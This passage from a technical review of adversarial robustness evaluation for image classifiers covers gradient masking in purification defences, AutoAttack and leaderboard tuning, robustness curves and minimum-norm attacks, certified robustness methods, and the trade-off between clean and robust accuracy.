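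The evidence on diffusion-based purification suggests a much larger fall. This defence adds noise to an image, then uses an image generator to remove both the noise and, ideally, the adversarial change. Because the process is random and repeats many steps, it can mask gradients in two ways. *Auto-ART* reports that Kassis and others (2025) found two flaws in earlier tests, which used incorrect gradients through the generator and purified each image only once. Robustness collapsed after both flaws were corrected, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. *Auto-ART* is a single-author preprint and a second-hand source for this result, though it also reports that another group confirmed the result independently.

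To see the effect of the second flaw, suppose an altered image gets the wrong label after 30% of purifications. A single trial has a 30% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success. A majority vote would protect this image, since most purified copies still get the right label, but it stops helping once an attack with correct gradients pushes the error rate above 50%. *Auto-ART* recommends at least 50 draws per image for testing such defences.

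It is hard to say how common these problems still are. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, a paper mainly about language models, that many defence evaluations "still lack rigor". The three works they cite for this date from 2017 to 2020, so the remark is better evidence about that period than about current practice.

### Apparent robustness from the A1 training recipe

In their comparison of 326 ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues found a large gain in robustness from a 2021 training recipe called A1, which uses no adversarial training. A1 combines 600 passes through the training data with stronger image augmentation and a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Two shorter versions, A2 and A3, use 300 and 100 passes. They compared 19 standard networks with networks of the same designs trained with each version.

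Their measure was the geometric mean of relative robustness under FGSM and ten-step PGD, both with a budget of 8/255. An appendix repeats the comparison using AutoAttack. The last two rows of the table come from a separate comparison of 11 pairs of networks.

| Training | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 19 networks | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A3, 100 passes | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| A2, 300 passes | 0.41 | 0.05 |
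| A1, 600 passes | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Standard, 11 networks | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial, 11 networks | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A1 comes close to adversarial training under FGSM and PGD, but its gain shrinks from 0.35 to 0.02 under AutoAttack. The 0.02 gain is statistically significant but of little practical use. The extra training time raises the score under FGSM and PGD from 0.32 to 0.47 but makes no difference under AutoAttack.

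The two columns must come from different test settings. AutoAttack is stronger than FGSM and ten-step PGD, so with the same budget and images it should give lower scores, but the adversarially trained networks score higher under it. The most likely explanation is that AutoAttack was run with a smaller budget, such as RobustBench's usual 4/255 for ImageNet. That would strengthen the case against A1. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a network that keeps only 5% of its correct answers at the smaller budget can't keep more at the larger one. If the mismatch has some other cause, the comparison is less conclusive, but the fall from 0.47 to 0.05 in networks without adversarial training would still need an explanation.

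Hesse and colleagues suggest that A1 increases the distance between images and the decision boundary. The AutoAttack results don't fit this explanation well, because a greater distance should help against every attack. Gradient masking fits the results better, since the unusual training loss may produce class scores for which the cross-entropy gradient is a poor guide, and longer training could make this worse. The PGD settings may also have contributed. The paper's formula makes each step as large as the whole perturbation budget, which weakens the attack, though the code may use smaller steps.

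The appendix does not show which explanation is right. To find out, one could run PGD on an A1 network with smaller steps, and then with the difference of logits ratio as the loss. The gain came from the attack's settings if smaller steps alone remove it, and from the cross-entropy gradient if only the new loss does.

Hesse and colleagues chose not to use AutoAttack as their main measure, partly because nearly every network without adversarial training scores below 0.1 on it, so it barely distinguishes among them. That matters for a study that ranks hundreds of ordinary networks, but someone who expects an attacker needs to know that nearly all of them fail. They also cite a criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability matters only if the system includes a detector, and the attacker would then try to evade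 that as well.

They also conclude that almost none of their findings would change under AutoAttack. The A1 effect does keep its direction, but its size changes. The choice of attack also affects which networks rank highest. The two measures have a rank correlation of 0.64 across the 326 networks, and with AutoAttack the top five networks in the study's overall ranking are all adversarially trained.

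### Whether leaderboards reward tuning to AutoAttack

Because AutoAttack is public and fixed, designers can run it on many versions of a defence and submit the one with the highest score. That version may be the one whose weaknesses AutoAttack is worst at finding, so the score can be too high even if nobody cheats. Athalye and colleagues compare attacks to test data, and by that comparison an attack used throughout development can no longer serve as the final test.

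There is some evidence that a defence could be tuned to score well against AutoAttack without being as robust as its score implies. *Auto-ART* reports that robust accuracy was lower under an attack by Guo and others, designed for imbalanced gradients, than under AutoAttack for 16 of 20 defences. This shows that AutoAttack often misses adversarial examples, but not that anyone had tuned a defence to it. MeanSparse is closer to the tuning that critics fear, since its lead on RobustBench disappeared once testers attacked the operation it adds.

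RobustBench's defenders can point to the same case, because the leaderboard also counts adaptive attacks, which led to the correction of its ranking. Most corrections are small, which suggests that AutoAttack estimates robustness well for ordinary adversarially trained networks.

But this safeguard works only if someone attacks the entry. Researchers are more likely to attack a network at the top of the ranking, so one in fortieth place may keep an inflated score for years. If a network has an unusual added operation and no adaptive attack result on record, it makes sense for an evaluator to attack that operation with BPDA before relying on the score.

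## Comparing models across perturbation sizes and proving lower bounds

Because the ranking of two classifiers can depend on the budget, a fair comparison needs the whole robustness curve. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel image $x$, or zero if it mislabels the original. For a test set of $n$ images, the curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x)>\varepsilon\big]$$

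A curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget starts at clean accuracy and can only fall as the budget grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed using such curves instead of scores at a single budget. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert used them to show that single-budget scores miss properties needed for a reliable comparison.

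### How two curves cross

Suppose an evaluator tests two networks, P and Q, on the same five images. The table gives the smallest change to each image that fools each network, measured in the L-infinity norm in units of 1/255.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Network Q | 1 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 17 | 8 |
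| Larger of the two | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 17 | 9 |

At a budget of 4/255, P has a robust accuracy of 80% and Q has 60%. At 8/255, P has 20% and Q has 40%, so the curves cross between these two budgets.

The area under a robustness curve equals the average smallest change, because each image adds a strip of height $1/n$ and length $d(x)$. The area is therefore 6 for P and 8 for Q. This summarises each curve in one number, but it doesn't show that P is better at small budgets.

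### Minimum-norm attacks

To draw a curve with AutoAttack, an evaluator has to run it again at each budget. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image. It needs only one run per image, because the sizes of these changes across all the images give the whole curve.

A common example is the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, designed to work with the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms and introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021). According to *HO-FMN* (2024), the attack starts from the original image with no limit on the size of the change, then alternates between two steps. One step uses the gradient to move the image towards a wrong label, within the current limit. The other lowers the limit if the classifier already mislabels the image, so that the next attempt has to succeed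 with a smaller change, and raises it if not. At the end, the attack returns the smallest change that worked.

This change can be larger than the true smallest one but never smaller, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

### How close an attack comes to the best known result

Nobody knows the true smallest change that fools a large network, so Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared each attack with the best result any of them found. They tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward pass to compute the scores or one backward pass to compute the gradient. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, they searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded.

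For each image, they kept the smallest change that any attack had found, and these changes gave a combined curve. The optimality of attack $a$ on one network is

$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}$$

Here $A_*$ is the area under the combined curve, and $A_a$ is the area under the curve from attack $a$ alone. Both areas are measured up to $\varepsilon_0$, the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. An attack that found no adversarial examples would have an area of $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$, so optimality runs from 0 for such an attack to 1 for one that matches the best known result on every image.

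For network P, suppose the combined attacks find the true distances 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, so $\varepsilon_0$ is 9 and $A_*$ is 6. Another attack finds 3, 6, 6, 8 and 12. The 12 counts as 9, so $A_a$ is 6.4. This attack's optimality is $(9-6.4)/(9-6)$, or 87%.

A targeted version of APGD had the highest average score across the CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity, at 97.6%, while the one-step FGSM averaged 62.9%. No attack scored 100% under any norm, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several attacks.

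The same attack could also score very differently depending on its implementation, so reporting only the attack's name leaves out details that can decide the result. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code but only about 26% in ART, a library of attacks. This drop partly reflects the query limit, because ART's version made five random starts instead of one and used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L-infinity, APGD scored 39.1% in the original code, which used the cross-entropy loss, and 97% in another library, AdvLib, which used the difference of logits ratio.

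### Attack ensembles and the attack frontier

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison of attacks into a method for evaluating networks. They call the combined curve of all attacks in a pool the attack frontier. Running every attack on every new network would take too much computation, so they wrote a program that selects a subset and the number of queries for each attack. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the queries that raise average optimality the most per query. The resulting sets of attacks use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, and each larger set extends the smaller one.

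The experiments covered 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 test images for each. The program chose its attacks using 17 of the networks, and the researchers kept the other 13 for testing. The table shows the number of these 13 networks on which the 12,000-query set did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve | Standard budget only | Average change in robust accuracy at the standard budget |
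|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so the new attack sets improve most on AutoAttack under L2. Under L-infinity at the standard budget, AutoAttack is slightly stronger. Comparing whole curves is less exact because AutoAttack gives no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines.

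The nested sets also let an evaluator reject a weak candidate early, because additional queries can only lower a network's curve. If a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the current network's curve after 12,000, it would still be below after the full test.

### How much rankings change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues used the AutoAttack runs to rank all 30 networks, including those used to choose the attacks. On CIFAR-10 under L2, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the perturbation budget changed. On ImageNet under L-infinity, all ten networks moved at least two places.

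In L2 tests on CIFAR-10, for example, a network trained against L-infinity changes kept 71.1% accuracy at the standard budget of 0.5, while one trained against three norms kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second network was more accurate.

The rank changes are evidence against relying on one budget, but they overstate the risk for someone choosing between similar budgets, such as 6/255 and 8/255. Nine of the ten budgets were percentiles of the smallest changes found, so they span most of the curve, from budgets where attacks succeed on few images to budgets where they succeed on most. Near the ends, the networks' scores are close together, and with 1,000 images a difference of one or two points may be due to chance.

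### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank networks without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues take the largest of the networks' smallest changes for each image. These values describe an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real one, and its curve is the defence frontier. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of network $f$ is

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{A(f)}{A_{\text{def}}}$$

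where $A(f)$ is the area under the network's curve and $A_{\text{def}}$ the area under the frontier. In the example with P and Q, the frontier has an area of 9, so P has a DOI of 67% and Q has 89%.

The DOI has the same denominator for every network, so it ranks them by their average smallest change. This gives one stable order but hides where the networks' curves cross. For example, it ranks Q above P even though P is better at 4/255. A network also gains as much from raising one image's distance from 20/255 to 30/255 as from raising another's from zero to 10/255, although changes of 25/255 can already mislead people on CIFAR-10. Scionis and colleagues advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their use.

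The index can rank the top models differently from a leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, the network with the highest DOI (87.7%) ranked third at 8/255, with 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 67.8% for the two ahead of it. The same network ranked in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

The frontier depends on the pool of networks, so a DOI of 87.7% does not mean that the network is close to the best robustness possible. No CIFAR-10 network in this pool scored above 67.8% at 8/255, while RobustBench's leader scores 73.71%. Adding that leader would probably lower the existing DOIs but could not reorder them, since only their shared denominator would change. A new attack could reorder them by reducing the smallest known perturbations more for some networks than for others. The attack pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, so a network with masked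 gradients can still get an inflated score.

### What a certificate proves

However large the pool, an attack that fails leaves open whether a harmful change exists. A certificate settles this for one image by proving that no change up to a stated size alters the classifier's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have both a correct label and a certificate covering the budget. As *LiST* (2026) notes, the true figure then lies between two measured ones:

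$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) obtains certificates by adding noise to the image. The method works with any base classifier, however large, because the proof depends only on the labels that the classifier gives to noisy images.

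1. Train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise added to every pixel value. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise.
2. Define a new, smoothed classifier. Its label for an image is the one that the base classifier would give most often to noisy copies of that image.
3. To certify an image, run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent label.
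4. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often this label appears. From the count, calculate a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the label's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
5. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, certify the image up to an L2 radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

Otherwise, abstain.

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. About 90% of the area under the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28.

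Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". The lower bound is then 0.90, and the certified radius is $0.5\times1.28$, or about 0.64. No change with an L2 length below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's label.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that would give these counts. A change $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues show that the shift does most harm if the base classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to it. In that case, the probability of "cat" falls to

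$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a probability. For a change of length 0.4, this is about 68%, so "cat" still wins. At 0.64 it reaches 50%, and beyond that another label could win. The radius is also the largest that anyone can prove from these probabilities alone.

An L2 radius of 0.64 gives little protection under L-infinity. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by $\varepsilon$ produces a change with an L2 length of about $388\,\varepsilon$. The certificate therefore covers all L-infinity changes only up to a size of 0.64/388, or about 0.4/255, which is a tenth of the standard ImageNet budget.

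More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability stays just below 1, so the radius can't exceed about $3.8\,\sigma$.

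The main practical drawback is computation time. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so 5,000 images would have taken more than six days on the same hardware. Predicting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but with so few copies the program abstained on 12% of the images. An attacker can also try to cause abstentions by finding a change that makes the vote nearly even.

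### Interval bounds, complete verification and Lipschitz limits

Other methods analyse the network itself. Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker can give it, then computes the resulting range of each value in the network, layer by layer. If the correct class has the highest score in the worst case, the image has a certificate.

Interval bounds can be much too wide because they treat related numbers as if they could vary independently. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.5 and a perturbation budget of 0.1, so it can range from 0.4 to 0.6. Two units in the network, $a$ and $b$, both copy this pixel, and the correct class leads by $0.1+a-b$. The lead is always 0.1 because $a$ and $b$ are equal. But interval bounds allow $a$ to be 0.4 while $b$ is 0.6, which gives a lead of $-0.1$, so the method cannot certify the prediction.

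Complete verification removes this slack by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, it could cut the pixel's range into four equal parts. Within each part, $a$ and $b$ differ by at most 0.05, so the lead is at least 0.05, which proves the image safe. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. A verifier can split on whether each unit's input is positive or negative. With enough time, this either proves the image safe or finds an adversarial example. But 30 units whose inputs could be either positive or negative can produce about a billion cases, and large networks have far more of these units.

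A third approach limits how fast the class scores can change. If the lead of the correct class changes by at most $K$ for each unit of L2 distance, a lead of $m$ gives a certified radius of $m/K$. The smallest valid $K$ is called the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives an upper bound on it, but ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network from operations that never increase distances, such as rotations. The certificate takes little computation and holds with certainty, unlike one based on a random sample.

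### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured both figures on the same networks in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They trained a "teacher" network with ordinary adversarial training, then trained a "student" of the same design to match the teacher's probabilities on attacked images while keeping the student's interval bounds tight. They used α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, to try to certify both networks. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. All budgets use the L-infinity norm.

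| Dataset and budget | Network | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 93.83% | about 0% |
| | Student | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | Student | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 41.99% | about 0% |
| | Student | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | Student | 31.14% | 28.19% |

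The gap between a network's two scores is the share of images for which the attacks failed to change the prediction and the verifier failed to prove that no attack could. For the CIFAR-10 student at 8/255, the gap is 0.85 points, so the student's true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. The teacher's gap is 42 points. It may well be more robust than the student despite this larger gap, but nobody can prove it with this verifier in a reasonable time.

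The zeros are rough estimates because Melis and colleagues tried only the first ten images for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They certified none of them, but a verifier that could certify 20% of a teacher's images would still fail on all ten about one time in nine.

Much of the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy depends on training. When Melis and colleagues gave the interval bounds less weight during training on TinyImageNet, accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the bounds became too loose for the verifier.

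The gap is larger across different networks. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, from SortNet, a network with a limited Lipschitz constant. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders at this budget. The top model on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack, about 33 points more. Because the two networks have different designs and the higher-scoring one has no useful certificate, this difference does not estimate how many adversarial examples the attacks have missed.

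Under L2, smoothing and Lipschitz methods have different strengths. The table gives certified accuracies only.

| Method | Dataset | L2 budget | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| HyCAS, smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 44.3% |
| LipNeXt, Lipschitz | ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, Lipschitz | ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% |
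| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | ImageNet | 1 | 37% |
| HyCAS, smoothing | ImageNet | 1.5 | 32.7% |

HyCAS, from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), beats every method in that paper's comparison, though not necessarily every published one. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using diffusion models, a kind of image generator, did better on ImageNet than its own approach, which runs 9 to 12 times faster.

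On ImageNet at a budget of 1, even the 2019 smoothing result of 37% is well above LipNeXt's. That estimate comes from only 500 images, but its margin of error, about four points either way, is too small to explain the difference. LipNeXt, however, gives a certificate without the 100,000 runs of the network that smoothing uses. On CIFAR-10, the leading network on RobustBench's L2 track keeps 84.97% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.5, while LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at the smaller budget of 0.42.

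A certificate also applies only to the norm it was proved for. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 70.6% at an L2 budget of 0.14. Under L-infinity attacks of 8/255, which can have an L2 length of 1.74, the network's accuracy fell to 21.0%.

### When a certificate is worth its cost

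How much robustness you give up for a certificate depends heavily on the perturbation size. On MNIST, the student's certified accuracy is slightly higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack, so choosing the student loses practically no robustness. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, choosing the student means accepting a proven 65.08% instead of an attack-tested 72.41%. At 8/255, SortNet has a proven 40.39%, while the leader has an attack-tested 73.71%. On robustness alone, SortNet would be the better choice only if attacks on the leader had missed adversarial examples for at least a third of all test images. Errors that large have occurred with masked gradients, but there is little sign of them in adversarially trained networks of standard design that have remained robust under adaptive attacks.

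Certificates make the most sense when the attacker is limited to small changes in the certified norm, a single failure would do serious harm, and the system has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also helps if the system can refuse to decide. For example, a service that checks uploaded documents could accept the label automatically when the certified radius exceeds the attacker's budget and send the other images to a person. If an accepted image was altered, the original lies within the certified radius and gets the same label, so the attack can't have changed the label. The label can still be wrong, because the classifier may have mislabelled the original. A small radius isn't proof of an attack, since an unaltered image that is hard to classify can also have one.

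Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification methods, and that the word "guaranteed" may create a security risk by raising users' expectations too far. A buyer who hears that an image classifier is "certified" should ask for the norm, the radius, the share of images certified at that radius and whether the guarantee is certain or statistical. An L2 radius of 0.64 is almost irrelevant to someone worried about stickers on road signs, because turning a single pixel from black to white already exceeds it.

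## The cost in clean accuracy, overall and by class

A robust classifier usually labels fewer unaltered images correctly than a standard classifier of the same design. In PRBench, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.85% to 83.83%. Researchers disagree about whether better training could remove such a loss.

### The argument that the conflict is inherent

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

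$$x_1=\begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

With $p=0.95$, the first feature gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the others is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, and the label shifts its mean only slightly, by $\eta$. If there are 10,000 of these weak features and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single one matches the label only 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

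An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$, here 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to $-0.03$. The weak features then look as they would under the other label, so a classifier that averages them is almost always wrong. The budget is too small to change the first feature from $+1$ to $-1$, so a classifier that uses only this feature has clean and robust accuracies of 95%.

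Tsipras and his co-authors proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p=0.95$ and a clean accuracy of 99%, the bound is 19%. Without an attack, the first feature contradicts the weak ones on about 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right. A classifier that errs on only 1% of clean inputs can therefore follow the first feature in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, the contradiction occurs on 95% of inputs, and the first feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the clean ones with the same contradiction, so it still follows the first feature at most a fifth of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

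The upper bound on robust accuracy rises to 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and to 95% when clean accuracy is 95%. More training data would not raise the bound, because the limit comes from the task itself.

Some experiments suggest that real networks also rely on weak features. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. With more images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss, as one would expect if standard networks need a lot of data to exploit weak features. On MNIST, a standard linear classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were barely informative about the digit, while a robust one gave them none. A classifier trained only on the more informative pixels was robust even without adversarial training.

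How much this matters for photographs depends on how well the reliable features predict the class. If $p$ were 0.99, the bound would allow a classifier with 99% clean accuracy to have up to 99% robust accuracy.

### The reply that real classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in real image data. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, using datasets including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (images from a subset of the ImageNet classes).

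| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Once a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in the last two datasets are excluded, every remaining distance is more than twice the perturbation budget.

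Suppose any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. A classifier could then label each input with the class of the closest image. A change smaller than $r$ leaves an image within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so this classifier makes no errors, with or without an attack. If the CIFAR-10 measurements held for all possible images, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because its bell curves overlap.

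However, measuring the distances between sampled images can't show whether the condition holds. A sample from the artificial task would pass the same test, because two inputs with 10,000 random features will practically always differ by more than 1 in at least one feature, far more than twice the budget of 0.06. Yet no classifier for this task can combine 99% clean accuracy with more than 19% robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the full range of images. Their theorem also gives no method for training the classifier, which requires every possible image of each class.

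Their experiments are better evidence that training methods cause part of the loss. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.84% of its training images correctly but only 83.51% of the test images. Under ten-step PGD, the figures were 93.45% and 43.51%. The network was both accurate and robust on its training images, but most of the robustness did not carry over to new ones.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced this gap. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. The benefit was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where dropout with plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 43.51% to 43.07%.

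Later results also suggest that much of the early loss was avoidable. The vision transformer by Wu and others reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, far above the 2020 networks on both. The rest of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy may remain, however. Bartoldson and others estimated that people would correctly label only about 90% of attacked images. If so, perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 is probably out of reach for any classifier.

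### Classes of unequal size

A trade-off can also arise because some classes are more common than others. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues studied classes whose inputs follow bell curves in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2022). When two classes are equally common, the same boundary maximizes both clean and robust accuracy, but when one is more common, no classifier can maximize both, whatever the training method or amount of data.

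Suppose each input is a single number. One class has 90% of the inputs and a mean of $+1$, and the other has 10% and a mean of $-1$. Both classes have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move each input by up to 0.5. The table compares the best boundary when there is no attack to the best boundary under attack.

| Boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy on the small class |
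|---|---|---|---|
| $-1.10$, best without an attack | 93.0% | 87.8% | 46% |
| $-2.20$, best under attack | 91.1% | 90.1% | 12% |

The attack makes the two classes harder to tell apart, so assigning a doubtful input to the larger class is more often the better choice. Overall clean accuracy falls by only two points, but the number of correctly classified inputs from the smaller class falls by almost three quarters.

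CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so this effect can't explain the losses there. But it could be a problem in applications where the class of interest is rare, such as a disease in a set of scans.

### How TRADES sets the balance

Anyone training a robust network has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES makes this choice explicit with one parameter, $1/\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues derived its loss from their split of robust error into natural and boundary error:

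$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The term $L(f(x),y)$ is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The other term measures how much an attacker can change the network's output by altering the image. It needs no label, and minimizing it pushes the decision boundary away from the images. Plain adversarial training has no separate term for the unaltered image.

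If $1/\lambda$ is zero, TRADES is ordinary training. As it grows very large, the loss favours a network that makes the same prediction for every image. The next table gives results for values between these extremes. The CIFAR-10 results are for a ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, and the MNIST results are for a small network with a budget of 0.1.

| $1/\lambda$ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD |
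|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 gained about four points of accuracy under PGD for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 1 to 5 gained only about one. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range, so the loss depends strongly on the task.

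A better method can improve both clean and robust accuracy. With a larger network, TRADES at $1/\lambda=1$ reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the plain adversarial training of Mądry and others. Raising $1/\lambda$ to 6 lowered TRADES's clean accuracy to 84.92% but raised its accuracy under PGD to 56.61%. Because $1/\lambda$ changes the balance between the two, a report of a TRADES score should state the value used.

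### The gap to standard networks

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate a standard network would have been. Bunzel therefore subtracted a standard network's clean accuracy from that of each of the 186 RobustBench networks in VanillaBench. For the standard accuracy, Bunzel used the best and median results from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, and the accuracy of a standard network with the same design as the robust one.

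The table gives the average number of points by which the robust networks trail each reference.

| Track | Mean clean accuracy | Best standard network | Median standard network | Same or related design | Exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 87.49% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 networks) |
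| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 66.61% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 73.12% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 networks) |

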